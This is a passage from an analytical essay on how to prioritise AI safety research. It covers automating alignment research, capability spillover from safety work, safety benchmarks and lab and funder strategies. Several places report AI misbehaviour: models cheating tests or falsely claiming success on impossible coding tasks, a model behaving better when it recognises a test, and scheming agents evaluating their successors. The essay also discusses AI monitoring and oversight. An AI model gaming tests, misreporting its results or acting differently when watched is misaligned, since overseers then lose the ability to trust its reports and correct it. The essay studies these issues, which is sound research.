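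A more sceptical reader agreed that a half-finished paper on decision theory would be better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such work about ten times less useful. It takes time away from monitoring or policy, and a mistaken theory could send AI researchers in the wrong direction. The reader also suspected that theorists like the argument because it justifies what they were already doing. In the running example, the reduction was also tenfold before counting any help from AI, because Project B was a tenth as likely to be ready by 2029 as by 2035. So the sceptic is in effect claiming that handing the work to AI systems makes little difference.

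Nobody knows how much more AI systems would achieve by continuing a partial research programme than by starting from scratch. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) proposes giving AI agents the notes, meeting records and code from research projects that people have since completed, then measuring how well the agents carry on. Experimenters could adapt this to measure how much the early work helps by giving some agents more of it than others.

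One commenter concluded that people who leave an approach unfinished should hand over a way to verify it, along with evidence about whether it can work at all. Exact definitions of safety, which the theory institutes Resolution and RESI both want, would help with verification. An AI system could search for a proof that a training method meets the definition, and software could check the proof. People would still have to judge whether the proof's assumptions describe how laboratories train real models.

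Waiting also makes more sense for some projects than for others. Another commenter recommended delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering cheap. But collecting data on slow processes is worth starting early, and the commenters gave research on ageing as an example. AI systems may one day analyse such data in an afternoon, but only if somebody started collecting them years earlier.

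### What AI systems can do in research now

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects such a system could also do alignment research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents complete researchers' tasks without human help.

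| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | – | 25% |

Agents' success rates have roughly doubled or better in seven months, but better models may not be the only reason. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegate, and may have become better at choosing suitable ones. Success rates differ more between kinds of task than between the two task lengths. Ease of verification doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do best, since people can test serving code by running it.

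A 46% success rate is useful when a person notices each failure and steps in, but it would be nearly useless for a long unsupervised programme. If a result depended on ten such tasks all succeeding, unsupervised agents would reach it about once in 2,400 attempts. OpenAI's earlier report found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the 4–8 hour tasks that succeeded.

People also still make most of the large decisions. In OpenAI's data up to August, very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", output that looks acceptable but has little value. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly on open-ended research tasks and treats this as an unresolved bottleneck.

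The weakness in judgement may not last. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of its AI research Claude leads, which means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision. The Rundown AI reports that the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. (Claude produced some of the ratings behind these figures.)

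Cotra estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working, starting from METR's finding that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before:

- Better methods are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power for training. To double the overall pace, researchers must improve their methods two to three times as fast.
- Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and computing count equally and multiply, a threefold gain from labour alone takes nine times the labour, and a twofold gain takes four times.
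- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times the old level.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12 times. Cotra compares the effect to researchers having ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than each gaining nine colleagues. This is relevant to work with many steps that must be done in order, because AI that thinks faster could shorten each step. A theory programme also needs little computing power for experiments, so it might gain more than capabilities research from the same increase in labour.

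The estimate depends on a very simple formula, and Cotra considers much higher or lower figures plausible. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research from accelerating further over the next year, but alignment research could have its own bottleneck.

### Automating alignment research

Agents have begun to do alignment research too. Bowkis and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents tried to improve a score chosen by people. One such score comes from experiments on *weak-to-strong generalisation*, where a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the *performance gap recovered*:

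**(trained model's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)**

The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the strong model trained by that supervisor gets 75%, and the ceiling is 80%, the method has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

An agent can try hundreds of training methods against a score like this, and people can see at once which worked best. But computing the score requires the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment simulates. A high score therefore doesn't show that a method will also work when people really are the weaker party, and somebody must still judge whether it will.

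Bowkis and colleagues describe a full programme in which each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the probability looks high enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess their successors. People delegate more of the work at every step.

The chain can fail even if no agent sabotages it, because alignment research includes judgements that people often get wrong. An agent could produce a convincing safety assessment that contains an error nobody notices. Human researchers make such errors as well, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to catch:

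- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested for scheming.
- Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.
- Agents can produce far more research than people have time to review, and may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

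Current models provide some evidence of the problem. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of attempts. These figures would overstate the rate in ordinary work, where honest success is usually possible. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Combining results that share a weakness is harder. Imagine ten papers, each of which halves the odds that a new model is scheming. A reviewer who starts at even odds and treats the papers as independent ends up with about a 0.1% probability of scheming. Now suppose that none of the papers contains a mistake, but all ten rely on one theory of how models behave, and after reading them the reviewer still gives the theory a 20% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers provide no evidence and the odds are even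 again. The probability of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times higher.

Mathematics has had a milder version of this problem. On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others that day. Mathematicians can correct errors like this quickly, and nobody gets hurt in the meantime, but an error in a safety assessment might be discovered only after the developer has deployed a dangerous model.

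A reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggested that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can ultimately judge capabilities work by revenue or other objective measures and can try again after a failure. But they can rely only on fallible human judgement to decide whether a system is aligned.

### Whether people must solve the problem first

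John Wentworth argues that anyone able to hand over alignment research to AI systems safely has already done the hard part. To do so, he says, people must be able to tell good alignment work from work that only looks good, and must make sure that the AI systems' more powerful successors stay aligned. He considers these two problems the core of aligning superintelligence.

Ryan Greenblatt replied that people could decide whether to trust an AI system's judgement, taste and reasoning by studying it on other questions, without having to verify each piece of alignment research. He thought that careful, laborious use of methods from the current paradigm could bring the risk of handing over to superintelligence down to perhaps 25%, and could imagine being persuaded that it was considerably lower. Greenblatt asked whether Wentworth would object equally to a handoff to aliens or to another group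 of people. Wentworth thought a handoff to aliens would end in disaster, but that the outcome of a handoff to people would depend on the details.

People trust experts whose work they cannot check, mostly for the kind of reason Greenblatt gives. A patient, for example, can look at a surgeon's record without understanding the operation. Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to build a comparable record for AI systems. Researchers could test them on questions that people answered after the models' training data ended, or on problems that an expert can judge but a non-expert reviewer cannot. One team could also ask an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, tried to find them.

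A good record on such tests would support Greenblatt's position, but each test needs a known answer, and the important questions don't have one. Even an excellent record could mislead, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test. One alternative is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues note that some parts will still need difficult judgement, and that existing methods cannot properly combine answers whose errors are related. The other alternative is to learn enough about how models generalise to predict when good work on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked. Resolution is studying something close to this. The argument in the Bowkis paper is sound, though Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, co-wrote it and has an interest in its conclusion.

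Wentworth's conclusion therefore seems too strong, since people can learn something about an AI system's reliability without solving alignment themselves. But Greenblatt's reply shows only that another route might exist. He still estimates the remaining risk to be high enough that most people would want to reduce it before relying on that route.

In a talk at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called safely automating alignment research "basically the key question for solving alignment". In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), his intermediate goal is an AI system that can do this research at least as well as the best people. He would automate experimental research first, because experiments give clearer feedback, and then use the results to make conceptual research easier to evaluate and automate. Carlsmith thinks this has a real chance of working but could fail in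 many ways, including scheming by the AI systems and too little time or computing power.

AI systems will probably take over experiments before they can be trusted with theory. Human theorists would then be useful for longer than human experimenters, but if someone starts a theory programme now and hopes AI will finish it, the handoff might come too late. Theory that helps people check AI-led research is the easiest to defend, because it could be useful both before and after the handoff.

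### AI help in the running example

Suppose AI help raises Project B's chance of being ready by 2029 from 5% to 40%. On the short view, its score becomes:

3 × 0.8 × (70% × 40% + 20% × 50% + 10% × 80%) = 1.10

| View | Project A | Project B without AI help | Project B with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.34 |
| Short | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.10 |

The ranking reverses on the short view, so the theory programme is now ahead on every view. It needs only a 17% chance of being ready by 2029 to match the monitor. The calculation leaves its chances of being ready by 2035 and 2045 unchanged, although AI help would presumably raise those too.

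But Project B's score should count only what the project adds. If AI systems starting from scratch would have a 30% chance of producing the same theory by 2029, the programme's early work raises that chance by 10 percentage points, and its score on the short view falls to 0.60. The same applies to Project A, since much of the work on a monitor is engineering. If there is a 50% chance that AI agents would soon build an equally good monitor without the project, its score halves to 0.36.

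The 40% also assumes that a theory which appears finished is correct. If only some of the theories completed with AI help by 2029 are sound and the rest are useless, Project B still beats the monitor's original 0.72 on the short view as long as at least 35% are sound. If a developer relies on a wrong theory, and this does as much harm as a sound theory does good, the threshold rises to 67%. In that case, AI help would add nothing to Project B's score of 0.52 if half the theories were sound, but better checking that raised the share to 80% would lift the score to 0.87.

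## Capability work as a safety intervention

Safety research can make transformative AI arrive sooner, because a method that makes an AI system behave as people want often also makes it more useful and profitable. The scores for Projects A and B so far don't account for any effect a project might have on the arrival date. *Capability spillover* is the increase in AI ability that safety research causes as a side effect, whereas supporters of a capability intervention want the increase.

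Arguments about both rely on *differential technological development*, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. Bostrom thought people had some power over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be in place before many independent powers had such weapons.

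*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al, 2022) presented the idea as a principle for research funders and regulators. Its precedent is climate policy, which pushes low-emission technologies ahead of others. A peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024), recommends advancing technologies that defend against a dangerous technology, make it safer or replace it. The approach only works if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and the article finds that both are sometimes possible.

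*“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three possible benefits of slowing a technology down, which are that technologies arrive in a better order, more gradually, or later. A project can therefore improve the order and still do harm by making everything arrive sooner.

### Six months of safety for two months of capability

Suppose transformative AI would otherwise arrive 36 months from now. A project speeds up the development of one safety method by six months, but its results also help AI developers, so transformative AI arrives in month 34.

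| Safety method | Ready without the project | Ready with the project | Timing against AI, without the project | Timing against AI, with the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's method, if due in month 39 | 39 | 33 | 3 months late | 1 month early |
| The project's method, if due in month 30 | 30 | 24 | 6 months early | 10 months early |
| The project's method, if due in month 46 | 46 | 40 | 10 months late | 6 months late |
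| Another team's method, due in month 35 | 35 | 35 | 1 month early | 1 month late |

If the project's method was due in month 39, the project finishes it in time and could prevent a catastrophe. If it was due in month 30, it would have been ready anyway, and the project mainly leaves everyone else with two months less. If it was due in month 46, it still arrives too late, although being six months late is better than being ten months late if the danger builds up over time. The other team's method would have been ready in time without the project, but now it is a month late.

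So the project can do net harm even if it advances safety three times as much as capabilities. Suppose each safety method protects against a separate risk of the same size, and has a 2% chance of being finished in any given month around AI's arrival. The project's own method gains four months relative to AI, which raises its chance of being in time by 8 percentage points. Every other method loses two months, which lowers its chance by 4 percentage points. The project breaks even if there are two other methods and does net harm if there are three or more.

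### Learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute about spillover concerns learning from human feedback, which researchers applied to simulated robots and then to language models. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Critics think this research sped up AI more than its safety benefits justified.

Christiano defended the work in early 2023. He had never expected the simple method to be enough for very advanced AI, because people cannot always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could cause a disaster too quickly for anyone to respond. But more ambitious methods such as debate need much of the same machinery. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in how it would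 later go wrong. He wanted to get the basic version working so that people could study its failures and try to fix them.

Christiano also thought the spillover was small. Others would have had growing commercial reasons to develop the method, and safety researchers were a small part of the workforce improving AI. Holding the method back might even have created an *overhang*, in which people underestimate AI for longer and then scale it up more abruptly. He would much rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because that leaves less room for a sudden increase in spending. His "wild guess" was that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent between 2017 and 2020, bringing powerful AI closer by a few days.

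A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was far larger, comparable to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The critic believed that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. Someone defending the research gave more credit to ChatGPT's free and convenient chat interface, and to the fact that most people had not noticed how good language models already were. The defender thought they would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

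The critic and the defender disagreed less once they settled what they were counting. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. The defender accepted that as plausible and estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic still thought this $10 billion would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as the same amount of other investment.

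Two comparisons might have shown how much human feedback contributed. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-3.5, the first trained on highly rated examples and the second with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The defender had seen direct comparisons in which the second was only modestly better, though OpenAI may have changed other things too. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently trained without RLHF, behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable, but that comparison relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it.

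Another commenter argued that if others would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work had no safety benefit either. The reply was that doing something sooner and in a different way matters. That is true, but it matters for the harm as well as the benefit. So Christiano's case depends on whether safety researchers gained more from getting the method early than they lost from AI arriving days or weeks sooner, and the commenters spent far more effort estimating the loss than the gain.

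### When lost time cannot be replaced

Nate Soares objects to justifying research on the grounds that it advances alignment more than capabilities. In his toy model, aligning advanced AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people working in parallel could divide up 900 of those, in chunks that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four chunks that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them.

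If AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to succeed. A project that brings AI two years closer makes success impossible, even if it also completes all 900 years of the work that researchers can do in parallel. Soares thinks many researchers who offer "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress" are making this kind of trade. Many people can observe the behavior of current models at once, but finding the right concepts may take several generations of researchers, each trained on the imperfect ideas of the one before.

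He is more positive about agent foundations, even though a breakthrough there might also advance capabilities. This research contributes to the slow theoretical work, and he expects the people doing it to be more careful about what they publish.

Soares's example has a sharp deadline. If AI were 40 years away, or 15, losing two years would not change whether the 25-year chunks were finished. The harm from a speed-up therefore depends on how likely AI is to arrive just after the theorists finish. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it arrives in the year after they finish, spread evenly over the year. Bringing AI forward by three days then lowers the chance of success by about 0.08 percentage points, and bringing it forward by four weeks lowers it by about 0.8 points. Christiano's work could easily have had enough safety benefit to outweigh the smaller loss. Outweighing the larger loss would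 take a substantial benefit, and a project that brought AI forward by two years would be very hard to justify.

Christiano and Soares also disagree about when most useful safety work will happen. Christiano expects the great majority of it to come when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he thinks early delay buys relatively little. Soares accepts that many more people will work on alignment then, but says they will not have enough consecutive years. (AI researchers that think faster might shorten the steps, which would weaken his argument.)

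One of Soares's readers pointed out that most of the ways present work could help alignment are still in the future. People can therefore reach almost any conclusion about a project's net effect, and those who work on it will want a favourable one.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Measurements could reduce wishful thinking. Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything that ordinary AI progress would not improve anyway. They defined "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

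They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of maths, medicine and common sense. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and found the single weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation and gave each model a capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between the two rankings. This correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they have no consistent relationship and −1 if one reverses the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant safer behaviour.

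| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY, used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| Everyday moral judgement (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Conversation that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get round a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
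| Not repeating a user's opinions back to them | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The strong negative result for weapons knowledge is unsurprising, because a model's knowledge of biology grows with its general knowledge.

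Measures of calibration show how the overlap can arise. One model might answer 90% of questions correctly and always state 90% confidence, while another answers 60% correctly and always states 60%. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a measure of calibration error alone gives both a perfect zero. The *Brier score* averages the squared difference between a model's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. The first model scores 0.09 and the second 0.24 because the first answers more questions correctly. Across the language models Ren and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with better Brier scores and 0.20 with the calibration-only measure.

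A high correlation doesn't mean that a research project has a large spillover. Researchers could raise a fixed model's TruthfulQA score by training it to avoid misconceptions, without making it better at anything else. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that holding the model constant would help, but note that people often abandon such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. Their results are more useful for deciding what to neglect. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, safety researchers can work on one that will persist or get worse. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, which is a much stronger claim than correlations between benchmarks can support.

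Newer benchmarks are designed more deliberately to separate safety from ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures models' factual accuracy separately from whether they stay honest under pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested whether models would use dangerous capabilities and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

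Results like these can change with the choice of models. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a correlation of −0.44 between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios across 21 models, but −0.16 across 40. For resisting jailbreaks, the correlation with capability rose from 0.08 with 21 models to 0.34 with 41. Given the uncertainty, neither change was clearly real. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared with 18. A quarter of random groups of seven models gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

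Low capability can look like safety. AgentHarm, one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe. Of 18 models, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest, but it was also the worst at recognising harmless behaviour in another benchmark. That benchmark is flawed too, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on its main score. Wang and colleagues treat all their analyses as exploratory. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and also found serious weaknesses in what they measure.

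Researchers could test for spillover directly by applying a safety method to a fixed model and measuring every important ability before and after. They could then express any gain as weeks of ordinary AI progress. The test would still miss the indirect effects that dominated the argument about ChatGPT, such as new investment and races between companies.

### Advancing protective capabilities on purpose

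Some added AI capabilities may be worth having. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for speeding up particular AI applications that would help humanity survive. They choose applications by asking what people must do to deal with a major risk: see it coming, agree on a response and carry it out.

Forecasting systems with a strong public track record could help people see a risk coming, and might persuade rivals to accept the same forecast. AI negotiators could search for agreements that many parties would accept, and AI inspectors could check compliance with a treaty without revealing the secrets they saw. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest responding to risks with automated safety research, better information security, and systems that detect outbreaks early or stop people from synthesising dangerous viruses.

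Outside effort probably won't bring an important application forward by decades, since companies will build whatever is profitable soon after it becomes possible. For the most obviously valuable products, it might save only weeks or a few months. It could save many months or even years when customers pay little for the benefit or few people have thought of the product.

A few months could still matter because AI is improving so quickly. If AI can design a new pathogen in month 20 and a screening system is ready in month 22, people are unprotected for two months. Finishing the system three months earlier would close that gap. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so each month of delay now covers about two months of progress at the old pace.

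Forethought describes several ways to speed up an application:

- Collect specialised training data and create tests that reward good performance.
- Build software around existing models to make them better at the task.
- Persuade companies or governments to reserve computing power for it.
- Remove other obstacles, for instance by improving the interface or preparing institutions to use it.

Most of these applications need no international agreement, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often does. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on them now, and that more than half eventually could. The 30% is their judgement rather than a calculated figure.

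They acknowledge that the proposal has risks. Coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could help people extort one another with credible threats, or lock in important decisions before humanity is wise enough to make them.

Spillover also differs greatly between their examples. AI developers would learn very little from a better interface for an outbreak-detection system. But records of how safety researchers work, which Forethought suggests collecting as training data, could also help train AI to do capabilities research. A benchmark has a similar problem, because the competition that makes it useful for safety may also produce methods that work for other purposes. Thinking Machines' question about cyber defence, from the opening section, is good because it covers the spillover as well as the intended ability.

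### When faster progress could lower risk

Some economists and philosophers defend faster technological progress even when it isn't selective. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider a world in which the yearly risk of a human-caused existential catastrophe depends on the current level of technology. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is:

**S = e^(−X)**

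*X* is the yearly risk added up over all time. A century at 0.1% a year gives an *X* of 0.1 and a 90% chance of survival. If humanity passes through the same stages of technology twice as fast, *X* falls to 0.05 and the chance of survival rises to 95%. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain eventually and speed makes no difference. In either case, faster progress cannot lower the chance of survival.

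Trammell and Aschenbrenner then explain why the risk might fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and later falls. In this model, long-term survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, that is, if the parameter *γ* is above 1. With *γ* at 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is about 65%. Jumping ahead by ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

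That is a small gain from a huge acceleration, and it requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. The paper includes a case where this doesn't happen, because technology makes the world more dangerous while protective policies and tools improve at a fixed rate over time. The yearly risk at time *t* is (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2), where *k* sets the speed of technology. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 1.5 increases the total risk from 2 to infinity and reduces the chance of survival from 14% to zero. Soares describes a similar world, because his theorists need a certain number of years however fast AI advances.

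Another difficulty is that a technology may be most dangerous while people are developing it. If each new invention carries the same risk whenever it appears, speeding up doesn't change the total risk, and stopping could reduce it. This describes AI takeover better than a model in which risk builds up each year at a given level of technology, since the main danger seems to be creating a powerful misaligned system. Rushing could increase that danger. The survival result also assumes that a planner chooses the best safety policy, but companies racing each other may not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that extreme enough policy failures can make acceleration harmful.

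Bostrom now defends accepting considerable risk for a different reason. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, but 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when:

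**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If success brought only 20 extra years, the limit would be 33%.

These limits compare launching now with never launching, but safety work could make a later launch safer. On Bostrom's figures, each person has about a 2.5% chance of dying from something else during a year's wait. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk and a year of work would reduce it to 18%. After waiting, a person's chance of living to benefit would be 0.975 × 0.82, or about 80%, the same as with an immediate launch. If the work reduced the risk to 14%, the chance would rise to 84%, and waiting would be worthwhile.

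In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach the required capability quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest during that pause, when researchers can study the actual system. Christiano similarly thinks the best safety work will come late. The plan therefore depends on being able to pause. Companies that moved fast and then could not pause would take on the extra danger without the benefit. Bostrom also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

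Bostrom's answer also depends heavily on whose lives count. He cites a 2021 model by Binder in which it is best to keep waiting as long as the proportional gain in safety exceeds the background risk. For a launch that is 80% likely to be safe, someone who cares only about living people should wait if another year would add more than about 2 percentage points to that likelihood. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would use the risk of extinction instead of the risk of individual death. If that risk is 0.1% a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use, that person should wait even for a gain of only 0.1 points. Bostrom leaves a full analysis that includes future generations for later work, but notes his 2003 argument that counting them could justify even very long delays if they made extinction less likely.

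### Spillover in the running example

Suppose Project A, the monitor, makes AI agents reliable enough that companies buy more of them, and the extra revenue speeds up AI development. On the broad view, moving 1.4 percentage points of probability from 2035 to 2029 brings the average arrival date forward by a month.

Project B, the theory programme, contributes 1.2 units if AI arrives in 2035 but only 0.12 if it arrives in 2029, so it loses 0.015 units for each month that AI arrives earlier. Ten such programmes protecting against separate risks would together lose 0.15 units a month. The monitor gains 0.007 units a month because it works better on earlier systems. If the monitor brought AI forward by a little over three months, the net loss would cancel out its original score of 0.46 units. Speeding AI up by a few days, like Christiano's estimate for his own work, would barely affect that score.

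If AI help gives each theory programme a 40% chance of being ready by 2029, AI arriving early would harm the programmes much less. The monitor's net value would then fall to zero only if it brought AI forward by about 17 months. Without that help, a policy that delayed AI by three months would be worth about as much as the monitor.

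## How laboratories and funders divide their effort

Few organisations explain in writing why they favour one kind of safety research over another. Google DeepMind did so in April 2025 in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which described how the company meant to stop AI from seriously harming humanity. It mostly chose rougher, experimental approaches that were available sooner, because it was unsure whether approaches that could give stronger theoretical guarantees would be ready in time.

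The plan for preventing misuse is to find a model's dangerous abilities and keep malicious people from using them. Developers address misalignment by first trying to train a model that pursues the intended goals, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training failed. Both approaches depend on five assumptions about how AI will develop.

| Assumption | How the plan uses it | What the plan would lose if it were false |
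|---|---|---|
| The current paradigm continues | Safety methods fit into today's training process | If progress stalled, much of the research would matter less, but so would the danger. If another paradigm took over, many of the plans would no longer be appropriate |
| AI ability does not stop at the human level | AI systems help people judge work they cannot assess alone | Little protection, though some work on AI-assisted oversight would be unnecessary |
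| Timelines are uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Developers can apply the methods at any time | If AI came late, the stronger guarantees that slower research might have produced |
| AI could accelerate its own development | AI takes over more of the safety research | Little, because people would have more time to react |
| Ability grows without large sudden jumps | Researchers test each step and postpone risks they cannot yet foresee | The chance to prepare for the postponed risks |

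Shah and colleagues discuss failure mainly for the first assumption and briefly for the last. The other entries follow from how the plan uses each assumption. If the plan is wrong about the human level or about acceleration, the result would mostly be wasted effort, while a new paradigm or a sudden jump could leave people unprotected.

The case for the first assumption covers only the period to 2030. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and Shah and colleagues cite a study that found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by then. Like Scott Alexander, they also expect rival paradigms to attract little investment while present methods keep improving.

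Shah and colleagues define the current paradigm broadly, as any system that gains its abilities by applying learning and search to large amounts of computing and data, so GPT-6 Astra's looped design still counts. But their decision to set aside the risk that a model's goals might drift as it reasons rests partly on a narrower assumption, that current architectures limit how much reasoning a model can do in sequence. They thought the risk might not arise without significant architectural innovation. Astra's repeated layers are a small step in that direction, so the company may need to revisit this decision long before the paradigm ends.

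Google DeepMind has since changed parts of the plan. In September 2025 it released version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which puts the misuse plan into practice (cited in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). Its interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering in December 2025. The April 2025 paper still seems to be the company's fullest statement of its approach.

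Shah and colleagues consider their plan most similar to one that Anthropic published in 2023, but they put more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. OpenAI's 2022 plan concentrated on automating alignment research, while Google DeepMind preferred to use automation to speed it up.

Anthropic and OpenAI now delegate much of their research to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) quotes leaders of AI companies who admit that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". People still decide whether to release a model, but AI systems do most of the checking. Each week, Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity, and people read about 50 of them.

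This makes it more important to distinguish Google DeepMind's two defences: training a model to be aligned, and monitoring and restricting it. Shah and colleagues expect an aligned model to try its best when it helps to align its successor. Monitoring and restrictions can stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but they cannot make it try its best at that work. A company that hands over its alignment research to a model therefore needs the alignment training to have worked, even if its monitoring is excellent.

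### What funders and governments choose

Coefficient Giving judges grants by their expected return and expects to keep turning down even good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. Those bets are quite varied. Besides the $160 million for Resolution's theoretical work, its staff recently recommended over $70 million across two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to use models safely even if they are misaligned, and $68 million across three years for Epoch AI, which measures and forecasts AI progress. The technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an advertisement for a grantmaking fellowship.

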